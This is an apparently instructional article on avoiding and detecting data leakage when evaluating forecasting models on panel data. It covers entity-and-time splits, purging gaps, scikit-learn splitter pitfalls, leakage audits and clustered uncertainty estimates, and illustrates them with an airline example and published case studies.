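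*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites larger figures from earlier work on other kinds of data. Random splits overstated AUC by up to 0.16 in maps. In a study of human movement, performance fell from 0.91 to 0.66 when whole participants were held out. These examples probably overstate the typical effect, because people are more likely to publish and cite large gaps than small ones.

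### What makes the gap large or small

In the simple sales model, the gap grows as entities differ more in ways the inputs don't explain, and it shrinks with more context. The county and rainfall results fit this pattern, but neither study varied the amount of context to test it.

A model must also be able to recognise the entity to benefit from leakage. Hendel measured this by using a classifier to predict whether two records came from the same entity. Its AUC was 1.00 for drives and mortgages but 0.66 for students, where there was almost no gap. The gap also depends on how much the entity's identity reveals about the answer. Patients with carried-forward readings were slightly harder to recognise than drives, with an AUC of 0.99, but their gap was more than twice as large.

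Flexible models tend to gain more from leakage. Roth copied some test rows into the training data and compared six types of model. The effect was smallest for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent, and largest for unrestricted decision trees, which can memorise individual rows. Decision trees gained 0.011 more AUC than logistic regression with 5% of rows duplicated, and 0.064 more with 30%. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) also warns that duplicates matter most for tree-based models and models that rely on the nearest training cases.

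Duplicates alone can create a large gap between scores from random and grouped splits. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) describes a table with two crops, 23 years and nine copies of each yield. With five random folds, the chance that all nine copies land in the same fold is about one in 390,000, so the training data nearly always contains the yield being predicted. R-squared was 0.994 with this split and −0.204 with whole years held out. On a table without the copies, it was 0.54. Most of the inflation therefore came from duplicates and dates, so the result is not evidence of a large entity effect.

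### Leakage or a harder task?

Scores may fall on new entities because an entity is harder to forecast without its history, even if the score on known entities wasn't inflated. In the rainfall data, R-squared for the model with recent rainfall fell by 0.05 at new stations. R-squared for the seasonal average fell by 0.04, because it could no longer use the station's own past. Most of the model's loss may therefore come from missing information that a forecaster at an existing station would have. The score from existing stations is too high only if the weather service wants forecasts for places without a station.

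The test rows may also differ in difficulty between splits. A simple baseline that can't exploit the leak helps to check this. In the rainfall data, the AUC of the model with only station and date was 0.054 lower on the time split than on the row split. The AUC of the baseline, a seasonal average, was 0.012 higher, so the later years were, if anything, easier to predict and can't explain the model's drop. The model went from 0.042 above the baseline to 0.024 below it, a loss of 0.066. In the county data, a similar baseline for 2009 would have helped to show how much of the gap came from the recession.

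A stricter split sometimes tests a different task. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) distinguishes filling gaps in an area that the training points cover well from predicting in an area with no training points. Holding out a large block of the map tests the second task, so it can be too harsh a test of the first. Similarly, *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports its lowest scores when it holds out whole software projects, but notes that this split measures how well a model transfers to unfamiliar projects.

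When forecasts will be used for both new and known entities, analysts can report a separate score for each. *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026) does this for blood sugar forecasts in people with type 1 diabetes, with one task for new patients and another for patients whose earlier data are in the training set.

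## How is a leakage-free split built, step by step?

An analyst who starts by splitting the table by entity and by date can score one model separately on new and known entities. The order of the steps matters because many leaks come from processing the whole table before the split.

1. State the forecast: which entities it covers, when the airline makes it, how far ahead it looks, and which inputs are available by then.
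2. Choose the group key, which is the column whose values must stay whole. For forecasts about new routes, it is the route together with its return.
3. Remove duplicate rows, including copies of one flight under several flight numbers.
4. Assign every group to training or test and save the list. Do this before cutting series into windows or computing averages, so that each window goes wherever its series goes.
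5. Choose the date of the first test forecast.
6. Leave a gap by dropping training rows whose outcomes the airline would not have known by that date.
7. Compute each row's inputs from values available on its own forecast date. Fit scaling, imputation (filling in missing values) and target averages on the training rows only.
8. Divide the training rows again in the same way, and use that inner split to choose settings.
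9. Lock the test set until every choice is final, then score it once.

An analyst who forecasts only known entities can skip the assignment in step 4. The pseudocode below covers steps 4 to 7 for new entities.

```
held_out = a random fifth of the routes, drawn once and saved
start    = date of the first test forecast

for each row:
    if outcome_known_on < start:         period = past
    else if forecast_made_on >= start:   period = future
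    else:                                period = gap

train      = past rows of the other routes
context    = past rows of the held-out routes
test_known = future rows of the other routes
test_new   = future rows of the held-out routes

prepare = fit scaling, imputation and averages on train
model   = fit on prepare(train)
score   = compare model(prepare(test_new)) with the outcomes
```

Each row here has two dates, the day the airline makes the forecast and the day it learns the outcome. Many tables have only one date column, and an analyst who splits on it can easily train on outcomes from the test period.

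Saving the lists of training and test routes is safer than saving the random seed. A seed reproduces the split only while the full set of routes stays the same, so one newly opened route could move old test routes into training.

### Ten routes and ten months

Suppose the table covers ten routes over ten months, with one row per route per month, and each row's target is the route's sales that month. The analyst holds out routes 9 and 10 and months 9 and 10, which divides the 100 rows into four blocks.

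| | Months 1 to 8 | Months 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes 1 to 8 | 64 cells: training | 16 cells: known routes in the future |
| Routes 9 and 10 | 16 cells: new routes in the past | 4 cells: new routes in the future |

One model trained on the 64 cells can give three scores. The 16 cells on the right measure forecasts for existing routes, and the four cells below them measure forecasts for new routes. The 16 cells at the bottom left measure how well the model estimates sales during the training months on routes it has no data for, which isn't a forecast. Those 16 cells can also serve as context when the model forecasts the four cells for new routes.

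Four cells are too few for a reliable score. To get 20 test cells from a single split, the analyst would have to hold out about 45% of both the routes and the months, leaving only 31% of the table for training.

She can improve on this by rotating the held-out routes. She divides the ten routes into five pairs, holds out one pair at a time, and always tests on months 9 and 10. Each of the five models trains on 64 cells, and together they forecast all 20 cells from the last two months, each with a model that didn't train on that route. This takes five times as much computing. It also doesn't add any test dates, so a strike in month 9 would affect every fold.

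The analyst could also add test dates by using an earlier cut-off, training on months 1 to 6 and testing on months 7 and 8. Each model would then have only 48 training cells.

After the test, the airline should train its final model on all 100 cells. That model will usually be somewhat better than the tested models because it is trained on more data.

### How long the gap must be

Suppose that each morning the airline forecasts how many tickets a route will sell over 30 days, starting that day. The first test forecast is on 1 September, when the latest known sales are from 31 August.

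The target of a training row from 2 August ends on 31 August, so the airline would know it in time. The target of a row from 3 August ends on 1 September, so the analyst must drop that row and all later ones through 31 August. This step, which analysts call *purging*, removes 29 rows per route.

*4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting application, explains that a target h periods ahead generally requires a purge of h − 1 periods. The application doesn't set the purge automatically, so a user who forgets to set it gets a leak. If sales figures arrive five days late, the last usable training row is from 28 July and the gap grows to 34 days.

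The gap must cover the same dates on every route, not just the held-out ones, because a September fare sale would also raise the targets of late-August rows on the other routes.

When h = 1, nothing needs purging. In *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression*, Rosseti, Caravaggio and colleagues (2026) predicted yearly health spending from indicators for the previous two years, training on 1997 to 2013 and testing on 2014 to 2019. They needed no gap between the two periods, provided each year's figures come out before the next forecast.

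Researchers disagree on whether the inputs should lengthen the gap. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark for artificial time series, uses a gap of 168 hours, which equals both its longest forecast horizon and the age of its oldest input. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) adds together the 60 trading days covered by its inputs, its 20-day forecast horizon, and seven days to confirm an event. This gives a minimum gap of 87 days, and the paper uses 140 to be safe.

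*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) recommends a gap equal to the forecast horizon plus two to three times the time it takes for the data's correlation with their own past to fall by half. If that time is ten days, the airline's gap would be 50 to 60 days.

These longer gaps make the training and test data more independent, but a forecast doesn't require that. If a test forecast on 1 September uses average sales over the previous 60 days, it uses sales from July and August, which the airline would already know. A longer gap also makes the model more out of date than it would be in real use. An airline that retrains every day should use the 29-day gap. If it retrains once a year, the analyst should test a full year of forecasts, since most of them will be made long after training.

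The inputs do matter when some training data come after the test period. This happens in cross-validation that holds out each block of dates in turn and trains on all the others. Suppose the test forecasts run from 1 to 30 September. The last target ends on 29 October, which affects later training rows in two ways:

- Rows from 1 to 29 October have targets that overlap the test targets, so the analyst purges them.
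- Rows from 30 October to 28 December have separate targets, but their 60-day averages include sales from the test targets. Dropping these rows as well is called an *embargo*.

The first usable row after the test is therefore from 29 December. Some analysts set the embargo as a percentage of the data instead. With 1,000 days of data, a 5% embargo would be 50 days, which is ten days too short here.

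Even with a long enough embargo, the model still trains on data from after the test period. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) acknowledges this drawback. It divides its data into six periods and tests on each in turn, dropping five days on each side of the test period. It also runs a test that trains only on the earlier part of the data. An airline that wants to know how well it will forecast next month should rely on this second kind of test.

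Gaps can use up a lot of data. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation*, each fold has at least 756 training dates, 126 validation dates and 126 test dates, with a gap of 140 dates before validation and another before the test. At those minimums, the two gaps take up 280 of the fold's 1,288 dates, more than validation and testing combined.

### Preparing the data without the test rows

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, a guide to a widely used Python library, shows how much harm preparation can do. The example has 200 rows with 10,000 random inputs and a random yes-or-no target, so no model can do better than chance. When the code picked the 25 inputs that best matched the target across all the rows and only then split the data, the model's accuracy was 0.76. When it picked them from the training rows alone, accuracy was 0.5.

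The guide recommends a *pipeline*, an object that joins the preparation steps to the model. During cross-validation, the software refits the whole pipeline on each fold's training rows, so the scaling never uses the test rows.

A pipeline can't repair a column that already contains a leak. Rolling averages are a common example. temporalcv's *Common Pitfalls and Best Practices* warns that the standard Python function for them includes the current row, whose value the model should predict. Shifting the column by one row before averaging fixes this. A centred average is worse because it also includes later values.

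In a panel, the analyst should shift the sales column separately for each route. If she shifts the whole column at once, the first rows of route 2 receive the last sales of route 1.

Averages over several routes need even more care. temporalcv's code for a running group average shifts the result by one row within each group, which works if each group has one row per date. But if the group is "all routes from London", the previous row may contain another route's sales on the same day, or on a later day if the table is sorted by route. The analyst should first compute one average per date and then shift by date.

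Average sales by route can also leak outcomes within the training data. If a route has only two training rows, each row's own outcome makes up half of the route's average, so training gives the average too much weight. Computing each row's average from only earlier rows avoids this.

Filling in missing values can also carry information across the cut-off. If sales for 31 August are missing, filling the gap with the average of 30 August and 1 September puts a test outcome into the inputs. Repeating the value from 30 August avoids this. Similarly, if the airline defines a busy day as one in the top tenth, it should compute that threshold from the training rows. *MarathonTS* fits its scaling, thresholds and window lengths on training data alone.

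### What to do with a held-out route's history

In the toy table, routes 9 and 10 have eight months of sales before the test. The analyst may give the model those figures as context if the airline would have them in real use. For a forecast in month 10, she can add the actual sales from month 9 if they would have arrived by then. Known values from rows in the gap can also serve as context, because the purge excludes those rows only from training.

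The analyst must not use the held-out rows to fit the model, choose its settings or decide when to stop training. She also shouldn't include them in the averages she computes across the training routes.

Scaling is less clear-cut because a held-out route has no training rows to average. The analyst can use the average of the route's context, which the airline could also compute on the forecast date. For a route with no history, she has to use a figure from the training routes, such as their overall average.

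The training examples should resemble the test in this respect. If they all include months of history, the model isn't trained to forecast without it. She can hide the history in some of them so that the model also learns from the distance, the season and other facts about the route.

Some methods fit a separate small model to each series when forecasting. This is allowed for a held-out route if the airline would do the same. But if the airline plans to retrain its global model on a new route's first months, the route is a known entity after retraining, and the test should treat it as one.

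### Repeating the split for tuning

Most models have settings that the analyst chooses by trial, such as the depth of a decision tree. If she uses random cross-validation to choose them, data from the same route can leak between folds of the training set. The test score can still be fair, but the chosen settings may suit a model that recognises routes.

She therefore repeats the split on the 64 training cells. She holds out two of the eight routes and months 7 and 8, which leaves 6 × 6 = 36 cells for training and four for validation. If she rotates the held-out routes, she validates four models on 16 cells in total. After choosing the settings, she refits the model on all 64 cells.

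The split needs a gap before the test months and another before the validation months. With a one-month gap, the main training set shrinks to months 1 to 7, or 56 cells. Validation then uses months 6 and 7, and month 5 is the inner gap. Each tuning model trains on six routes over months 1 to 4, which is 24 cells, less than a quarter of the table. Both *4Cast Lab* and *MarathonTS* leave a second gap inside the training period.

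*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* allows a looser inner split. It recommends choosing settings with purged cross-validation, which may train on dates after the validation period, and confirming the result on a later period not used in the choice. This saves data when conditions are stable. If demand shifts from year to year, it may favour settings that work only when the model has trained on later data.

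Tuning inside every fold also takes time. In *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to validation for biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer give the number of model fits as

outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1)

With five outer folds, four inner folds and 20 candidate settings, that is 405 fits.

None of this work may use the test set. Suppose an analyst compares 20 equally good models on the test set, and each score has an independent random error of about 0.015 AUC. The best score will be about 0.03 too high on average. In practice, the models' errors are usually correlated because they share test rows, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. A simple precaution is to keep the test outcomes in a separate file that the tuning code can't read. If the analyst changes the model after seeing its test score, she needs new test data, such as the held-out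 routes' sales in later months.

### What the software guarantees

Most analysts use ready-made functions to split their data. The table lists five from scikit-learn, which scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide describes.

| Function | What it does | What it leaves to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| GroupKFold | Puts each entity in exactly one test fold | Training and test cover the same dates |
| StratifiedGroupKFold | Does the same and tries to keep the share of each class similar | Training and test cover the same dates |
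| GroupShuffleSplit | Draws a random share of the entities for each test | Training and test cover the same dates, and test sets can overlap |
| LeaveOneGroupOut | Tests on one entity at a time | Training and test cover the same dates |
| TimeSeriesSplit | Trains on earlier rows and tests on the next block | It ignores entities and relies on the order of the rows |

The library's most convenient function, train_test_split, can't take groups into account. By default it produces a row split.

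TimeSeriesSplit is easy to misuse on a panel because it splits by row order instead of date. Suppose the analyst sorts the toy table by route and asks for four splits. In the last one, the function trains on the first 80 rows, which cover routes 1 to 8, and tests on the remaining 20, which cover routes 9 and 10. Both sets span all ten months, so she gets an entity split. If she sorts by month, the same command gives a time split.

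Even after sorting by month, a split can still divide a month between the training and test sets. With the default of five splits, the second training set has 36 rows, including six routes from month 4. The other four routes from that month go into the test set.

The function's gap setting also counts rows, according to scikit-learn's *TimeSeriesSplit* page. In a daily table with ten routes, a gap of 29 removes less than three days, so the analyst would need a gap of 290 to remove 29 days. Cerqua and colleagues consider this function and its R counterpart, createTimeSlices, suitable only for single time series.

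None of the five gives an entity-and-time split. The four group functions put every row outside the test fold into training, whatever its date. A combined key such as "route 9, month 10" doesn't help. Each of the 100 cells would become its own group, which amounts to a row split. The analyst has to discard rows herself, which takes two extra lines:

```
for train_rows, test_rows in GroupKFold(5), grouped by route:
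    train = train_rows with outcome_known_on < start
    test  = test_rows with forecast_made_on >= start
```

On the toy table, this gives 64 training cells and four test cells in each of the five folds.

Several packages handle the dates of a panel correctly. The Python package panelsplit creates time-ordered folds and can also use them for preparation and tuning. Its main class, PanelSplit, takes the column of periods and cuts between them, so all rows from the same period stay on the same side. Macrosynergy provides similar functions that divide the list of unique dates. One of them, RollingKFoldPanelSplit, also trains on dates after the test period, so it isn't suitable for a final forecast score.

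In scikit-lego's *Model selection* module, the analyst sets the training period, gap and validation period as lengths of time, so the number of routes per day doesn't affect the split. All these tools split by time, so the same entities appear in both training and validation. To test forecasts for new entities, the analyst must remove the held-out routes from the training data herself.

The R package CAST separates both places and dates. Its function *CreateSpacetimeFolds*, written by Meyer, puts a row in the test set only if both its place and its date are in the held-out fold, and in the training set only if neither is. With five folds, the toy table again gives 64 training cells and four test cells. But the function assigns dates to folds at random, so a model can train on month 10 and be tested on month 3. It is designed for estimating values at unmeasured places and times, and someone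 who needs forecasts should use it only for the places and split the dates by hand. In the current manual, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2026) call it a very simple approach whose suitability depends on the choice of groups. The R package mlr3spatiotempcv offers the same method.

### Uneven groups, rare outcomes and few entities

A fifth of the routes may contain far more or less than a fifth of the rows. Suppose one of ten routes has 5,500 rows and the other nine have 500 each. According to scikit-learn's *GroupShuffleSplit* page, the test size is a share of the groups, so a setting of 20% holds out two routes. The test set then has 6,000 rows if it includes the large route and 1,000 if it doesn't, while 20% of the rows would be 2,000.

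GroupKFold tries to balance the number of rows by default, but it can't split the large route across folds, so one fold would have 5,500 rows and the others between 1,000 and 1,500. According to scikit-learn's user guide, GroupKFold balances the number of groups instead when shuffling is turned on. The *GroupKFold* reference page describes the opposite, so it is worth counting the rows in each fold.

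The analyst must also decide how to average the errors. An average over rows would mostly reflect the large route. An airline that wants to know the forecast error for a typical new route should compute each route's error first and then average across routes, since few new routes will be as busy as its largest.

Rare outcomes can leave a test set with no positives, so the analyst can't compute an AUC. If 5% of the cells in the toy table are positive and they occur independently, there is an 81% chance that the four test cells contain none. Pooling the 20 cells from the five rotated folds lowers that chance to 36%.

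StratifiedGroupKFold can spread the positive cases more evenly, but according to its scikit-learn page, it may not balance the classes when there are a few large groups. It also balances them over all dates, so a fold may still have no positive cases after the cut-off. According to the scikit-learn user guide, balanced folds hide some of the natural variation between samples, so the scores can look more consistent than they are.

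Setting a minimum number of positive cases in advance is a useful safeguard. *Optimal Stratified Allocation* uses a fold only if it has at least 20 positive cases in training and five each in validation and test. Many positive rows may still come from a few entities or a single week, so the analyst should also count the distinct entities and weeks with positive cases.

With very few entities, no way of splitting the data can add the variety it lacks. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30, and repeating the cross-validation with different folds doesn't increase it.

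If an airline has only five comparable routes, the analyst can hold out one at a time and report all five errors. With three routes, holding out one for testing and another for tuning leaves only one for training. She would do better to choose the model's settings beforehand, perhaps from another airline's data, and train on both remaining routes.

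## How can a split be checked, and how certain is its score?

A split can leak even when the analyst follows every step, for example because one route appears under two names. Four checks catch many such mistakes, though Baygin and colleagues warn that quick checks like these are never conclusive on their own. Even when nothing leaks, the score is uncertain if the split holds out only a few entities.

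### Counting shared keys

The quickest check is to calculate the share of test rows whose entity also has rows in the training data. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), which describes a collection of photographs of computer hardware, calls this share the leakage rate. For its photographs, the rate is 0.75 under a random split and zero under a split that keeps near-identical images together.

The result depends on which key the analyst counts. The table gives the leakage rate for the four splits of the 18-row booking table in the first section.

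| Key | Row split | Time split | Entity split | Entity-and-time split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flight number | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Route | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recording date | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Every test row in the entity split shares a route with the training data, even though no departure appears in both, so the split can't test forecasts for new routes. High overlap can be appropriate, however. In the time split, every test row shares a departure with the training data, which suits a test of forecasts for those same departures.

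The count misses an entity that has two keys, such as a flight that two airlines sell under different numbers. Different entities can also end up with the same key. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) used a public dataset of brain recordings in which an export had rounded long identification numbers, leaving 39 distinct numbers for 70 people. Grouping by the rounded numbers doesn't cause leakage, but it undercounts the entities.

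### The Brazilian ports audit

Sometimes the right key isn't in the table. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (Pacheco, Martins and colleagues, 2026) audits two studies that predict how long ships stay in port. Each berthing, or visit of a ship to a berth, has one stay time. The studies' data had a row for each load of cargo, with the berthing's stay time repeated on every row, so 2,074 berthings filled 153,331 rows.

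Both studies split the rows at random. When Pacheco and colleagues reproduced the split, 1,597 of the 1,644 berthings in the test set (97%) were also in the training set, identifiable by port, berth and date. The share of affected rows must be even higher, because a berthing is unaffected only if all its rows land in the test set, and that rarely happens when it has more than one or two rows.

They then compared R-squared under the row split and under a split that keeps all rows from a berthing together. The random forest uses the same inputs as one of the audited studies, which had reported an R-squared of 0.829. The random forest's figures are means and standard deviations over 25 random seeds.

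| Model | Row split | Berthing split |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by port, berth and date | 0.995 | about 0 |
| Random forest | 0.821 ± 0.005 | 0.204 ± 0.144 |

The lookup returns the average stay of the training rows with the same port, berth and date, without fitting a model. The random forest couldn't match the lookup because its inputs included the month instead of the exact date.

The spread of scores across seeds matters as much as the drop in the score. The score barely changed between seeds under the row split, which made it look precise. Under the berthing split, a fifth of the data is only about 415 berthings, and the score depended heavily on which berthings were chosen.

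Counting keys would not have revealed that one input, the berth, is unknown to a shipper planning ahead, because the port assigns it only when the ship moors. Even with whole berthings held out, a lookup by berth alone had an R-squared of 0.32.

The repaired score of 0.204 doesn't mean that ship stays are nearly unpredictable. Pacheco and colleagues held out whole berthings and reached 0.63, using different inputs and 489,326 berthings from seven years. They chose the held-out berthings at random from all seven years, so their score may not hold for the following year.

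### Searching for copies

An analyst who doesn't trust the keys can compare the series themselves. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* for the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for testing time series classifiers. In 17 datasets, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series.

The share of copies in a test set is a poor guide to how much they raised the score. In the Crop dataset, 16% of the test series were copies, and the MiniRocket classifier got 99% of the copies right and 72% of the rest. In PowerCons, 37% were copies, but accuracy was already 99% on the rest. In ElectricDevices, accuracy was lower on the copies (37%) than on the rest (75%) because some copies had conflicting labels.

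In 24 more datasets, Swelam and colleagues found no exact copies but did find a shared source, such as the same five people on both sides of the split. A search for exact copies would therefore have missed more than half of the 41 affected datasets.

Such a search also misses altered copies. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, describe a public dataset that contains part of an Australian electricity dataset, but with every value divided by 1,000. They also found copies of other datasets under new names or at a different frequency, such as hourly instead of every five minutes.

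Correlation ignores scale, so it can find rescaled copies, but it also produces false positives. In the booking table, the sales of flight 123 on 4 May and 5 May have a correlation of 0.999. The sales of flight 123 (London–Rome) and flight 560 (Madrid–Lisbon) on 4 May have the same correlation, because all booking curves rise towards take-off. The analyst should subtract the average curve first and compare what is left.

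Copies can also become too different from their source for any similarity threshold to catch. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) describes this problem with reworded posts, and traces each one to its original instead of using a threshold. Doing the same for a panel requires recording each series' source before anyone transforms it.

A search for leakage may find nothing because the search is broken. *PaMIR* (2026), which describes a collection of loan datasets, gives each of its leakage checks a positive control, a deliberate leak that the check must catch. An airline could copy a few training routes into the test data under new names, multiply their sales by 1.1, and see whether the search finds the copies.

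### Predicting the entity from the inputs

The analyst can also train a model to identify the entity. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports that classifiers trained to identify individual children from their movements reached 100% accuracy, although the study's aim was to distinguish autistic children from other children. Such signatures can last, as Ugail and colleagues could still recognise people from brain recordings made months apart.

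This check shows that a model could recognise entities, but not that it gained anything by doing so. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* describes a more direct test for data in which each person has one diagnosis:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all of a person's records get the same new label.
2. Retrain the model and score it under the row split.
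3. Repeat this many times and compare the average score with chance.

The new labels are unrelated to the disease, so an average above chance must come from recognising people. The autism researchers also ran this test and confirmed that their row-split classifiers were recognising children.

The test doesn't work directly if an entity's label changes over time, as a route's sales do. A rough substitute is to forecast each test row with the training average for its entity, like the lookup in the ports audit. If the full model does hardly any better, it may be doing little more than reproducing that average.

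A different test, shuffling labels row by row, can show that someone chose the inputs using the test labels, because the score then stays above chance. But it breaks the link between an entity and its label, so it can't reveal entity leakage. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes an R package that combines several leakage checks, treats its permutation test as a diagnostic, not as proof that leakage is present or absent.

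### Rescoring under coarser groups

If a score falls when the analyst keeps larger groups together, the rows in those groups probably shared something that helped the model. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* used this check in a study of 120 software projects. Its models predicted which lines of code programmers would remove soonest. The comparison covered lines added in one half-year, drawn from a sample of about two million. The measure was *concordance*, the share of pairs of lines that a model ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance.

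The author became suspicious when an early model had an AUC of 0.92 on held-out files. For a fixed model and dataset, splitting by file gave a concordance of 0.83, while splitting by commit (a set of changes that a programmer saves together) gave about 0.75. Training on earlier lines and testing on later ones gave 0.72.

A commit often adds lines to several files, and those lines tend to survive for similar lengths of time. The file split put some of them in training and others in the test. The author first attributed the leakage to lines that programmers had deleted together, but keeping each such group on one side of the split still gave a concordance of 0.77. The commit split gave a similar 0.75, so lines added together and lines deleted together probably both contributed to the leakage.

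Holding out whole projects, which tests transfer to unfamiliar ones, gave the lowest score. A tool that flags fragile code would normally have the project's own history, so this further drop isn't evidence of leakage. The drop from the file split to the commit split does indicate a leak, because when a line is new, nobody knows what will happen to the other lines in its commit. For each drop, the analyst has to ask whether the real forecaster would have the information that the stricter split removed.

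She should also keep the amount of training data and, if possible, the test rows the same. A stable score doesn't prove that a split is clean, because larger groups of routes still share the same dates, and an average computed over the whole table leaks test data under every grouping.

Concordance under the time split ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cut-off dates, so the 0.72 above came from the most favourable date.

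### Why rows overstate the evidence

Suppose an airline tests a model on 365 days of data from each of ten held-out routes, or 3,650 rows. If the model does badly on a route in June, it will probably do badly there in July too, so each extra day of data from a route adds little information.

Let m be the number of rows per route and r the correlation between the errors on any two days of the same route, with errors measured as in the score (absolute errors, for example). The variance of the average error is then larger than it would be for independent rows by a factor called the *design effect*:

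design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Each row shares its route with m − 1 others, and each of those adds r to the design effect. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 364 × 0.3 = 110.2, so the 3,650 rows carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

Adding more days hardly helps, because the number of equivalent independent rows can't exceed the number of routes divided by r. Ten years of data on the same ten routes would still be equivalent to 33 independent rows. Adding ten more routes would double that to 66.

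The standard error grows by a factor of 10.5, the square root of the design effect. If daily absolute errors have a standard deviation of 2 tickets, the standard error of their average is 0.35 tickets, whereas treating the rows as independent gives 0.03.

In practice the analyst doesn't know r, and routes may have different numbers of rows. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which she can compute directly from the data:

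standard error = √(sum of D² over routes) / number of rows

For each route, D is the sum of the differences between its rows' errors and the overall average error. D is large in magnitude when these differences all have the same sign, but if they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out. When Miller applied the method to language models' results on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

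The correction can overturn conclusions. In the code study, it widened the confidence intervals for the effects of 15 line features by a factor of 2.4 to 19. Before the correction, lines added at night seemed to disappear faster, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. After clustering by project, the p-value was 0.22.

Whether to cluster by route depends on whether the test is meant to cover new routes. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that the adjustment suits data that contain only some of the clusters in the population of interest, as in a test for new routes. An airline that forecasts only its own 1,000 routes has all of them in its data, but it will forecast new dates, so the relevant clusters are days. If it tests on 30 days and errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. The 30,000 rows are then worth about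 297 independent ones, or fewer if errors are also positively correlated from one day to the next.

### Scores and intervals by entity

The simplest safeguard is to compute one score per route. Suppose the mean absolute errors on the ten held-out routes, in tickets a day, are:

1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.2, 3.8, 5.3

Their average is 2.9 and their standard deviation is 1.01, so the standard error is 1.01/√10 = 0.32. With ten values, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, from 2.2 to 3.6.

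This interval is for the average over many new routes. An airline that will open only one route needs a wider range, which would run from about 0.5 to 5.3 if route errors followed a normal distribution. The list itself may be more useful, because it shows that one route did far worse than the others, and the analyst can then investigate why.

For scores that aren't simple averages, such as AUC, she can resample whole routes. She draws ten times at random from the ten routes, with repeats allowed, and includes all of a route's rows each time she draws it. She recomputes the score, repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. If dates are the main source of uncertainty, she resamples whole weeks instead.

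With few routes, this range is too narrow. For the ten errors above, it would be about 2.3 to 3.5. It also leaves out the effect of training on different routes, as in the Parkinson's audit, unless she retrains the model for every draw. Clustered standard errors have a similar weakness. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing language models, advises against intervals that rely on the central limit theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that these intervals also fail for clustered data.

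Comparing two models takes fewer routes than estimating either one's error, because a route that is difficult for one is usually difficult for the other. The analyst should subtract one model's error from the other's on each route, then compute the standard error of the differences. If both models have a standard error of 0.32 and their route errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.45 if the pairing is ignored.

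### What repeated splits can show

An analyst can also hold out a different random set of routes many times. The spread of the scores shows how much the score depends on which routes are held out. But repetition doesn't add any routes. In the ports audit, the scores from 25 splits had a standard deviation of 0.144. Dividing that by √25 would give a standard error of 0.03, which is too small because all 25 splits reuse the same 2,074 berthings.

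Baygin and colleagues describe a correction for comparing two models over R overlapping splits. If s is the standard deviation of the differences between their scores, then:

standard error = s × √(1/R + test size / training size)

In their example, one model beats another by 0.025 on average over 50 splits, with s = 0.040 and nine times as much training data as test data. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.00006, and the corrected test gives 0.09. At this ratio of training to test data, more splits can't bring the corrected standard error below a third of s. The correction is approximate, and if the split holds out whole entities, the training and test sizes should be numbers of entities.

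### Choosing the test datasets

A researcher who claims that a method works on forecasting problems in general is generalising to new datasets, so a dataset with 48,000 series counts as only one case. The result can also depend on which datasets the researcher picks.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on a range of public datasets, then looked for the selection that most favoured each method.

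| Datasets chosen | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not given here | 77% |

With four datasets, a typical number for papers in the field, six of the 13 methods could look best. One of them was Informer, a neural network that ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. The rank of ETS, a classical method that tracks level, trend and season, varied much less.

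These percentages show what is possible with selective reporting, not how often researchers do it. But a researcher who picked four favourable datasets by chance would publish the same misleading ranking. Roque and colleagues estimate that testing on six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of misidentifying the best method by about 40%.

### What a paper should disclose

Readers often can't check a split at all. In 65 of the 128 UCR datasets, Swelam and colleagues couldn't find the information needed to tell whether the training and test data came from separate sources. A statement such as "we used ten-fold cross-validation" doesn't provide it. A paper should give:

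- **The forecast:** whether it concerns known or new entities, how far ahead it looks, and how much history the model receives.
- **The group key:** which column stays whole, and how the researchers treated near copies such as return routes.
- **The counts:** the number of entities, dates and rows in each part, and the number of entities with positive cases if the outcome is rare.
- **The dates:** the first test forecast, the last training outcome, and the gap between them.
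- **The preparation:** which steps used data from outside the training rows.
- **The checks:** the leakage rate for each plausible key, and how the researchers searched for copies.
- **The choices:** how many models and datasets they tried, including those they left out, and how often they scored the test set.
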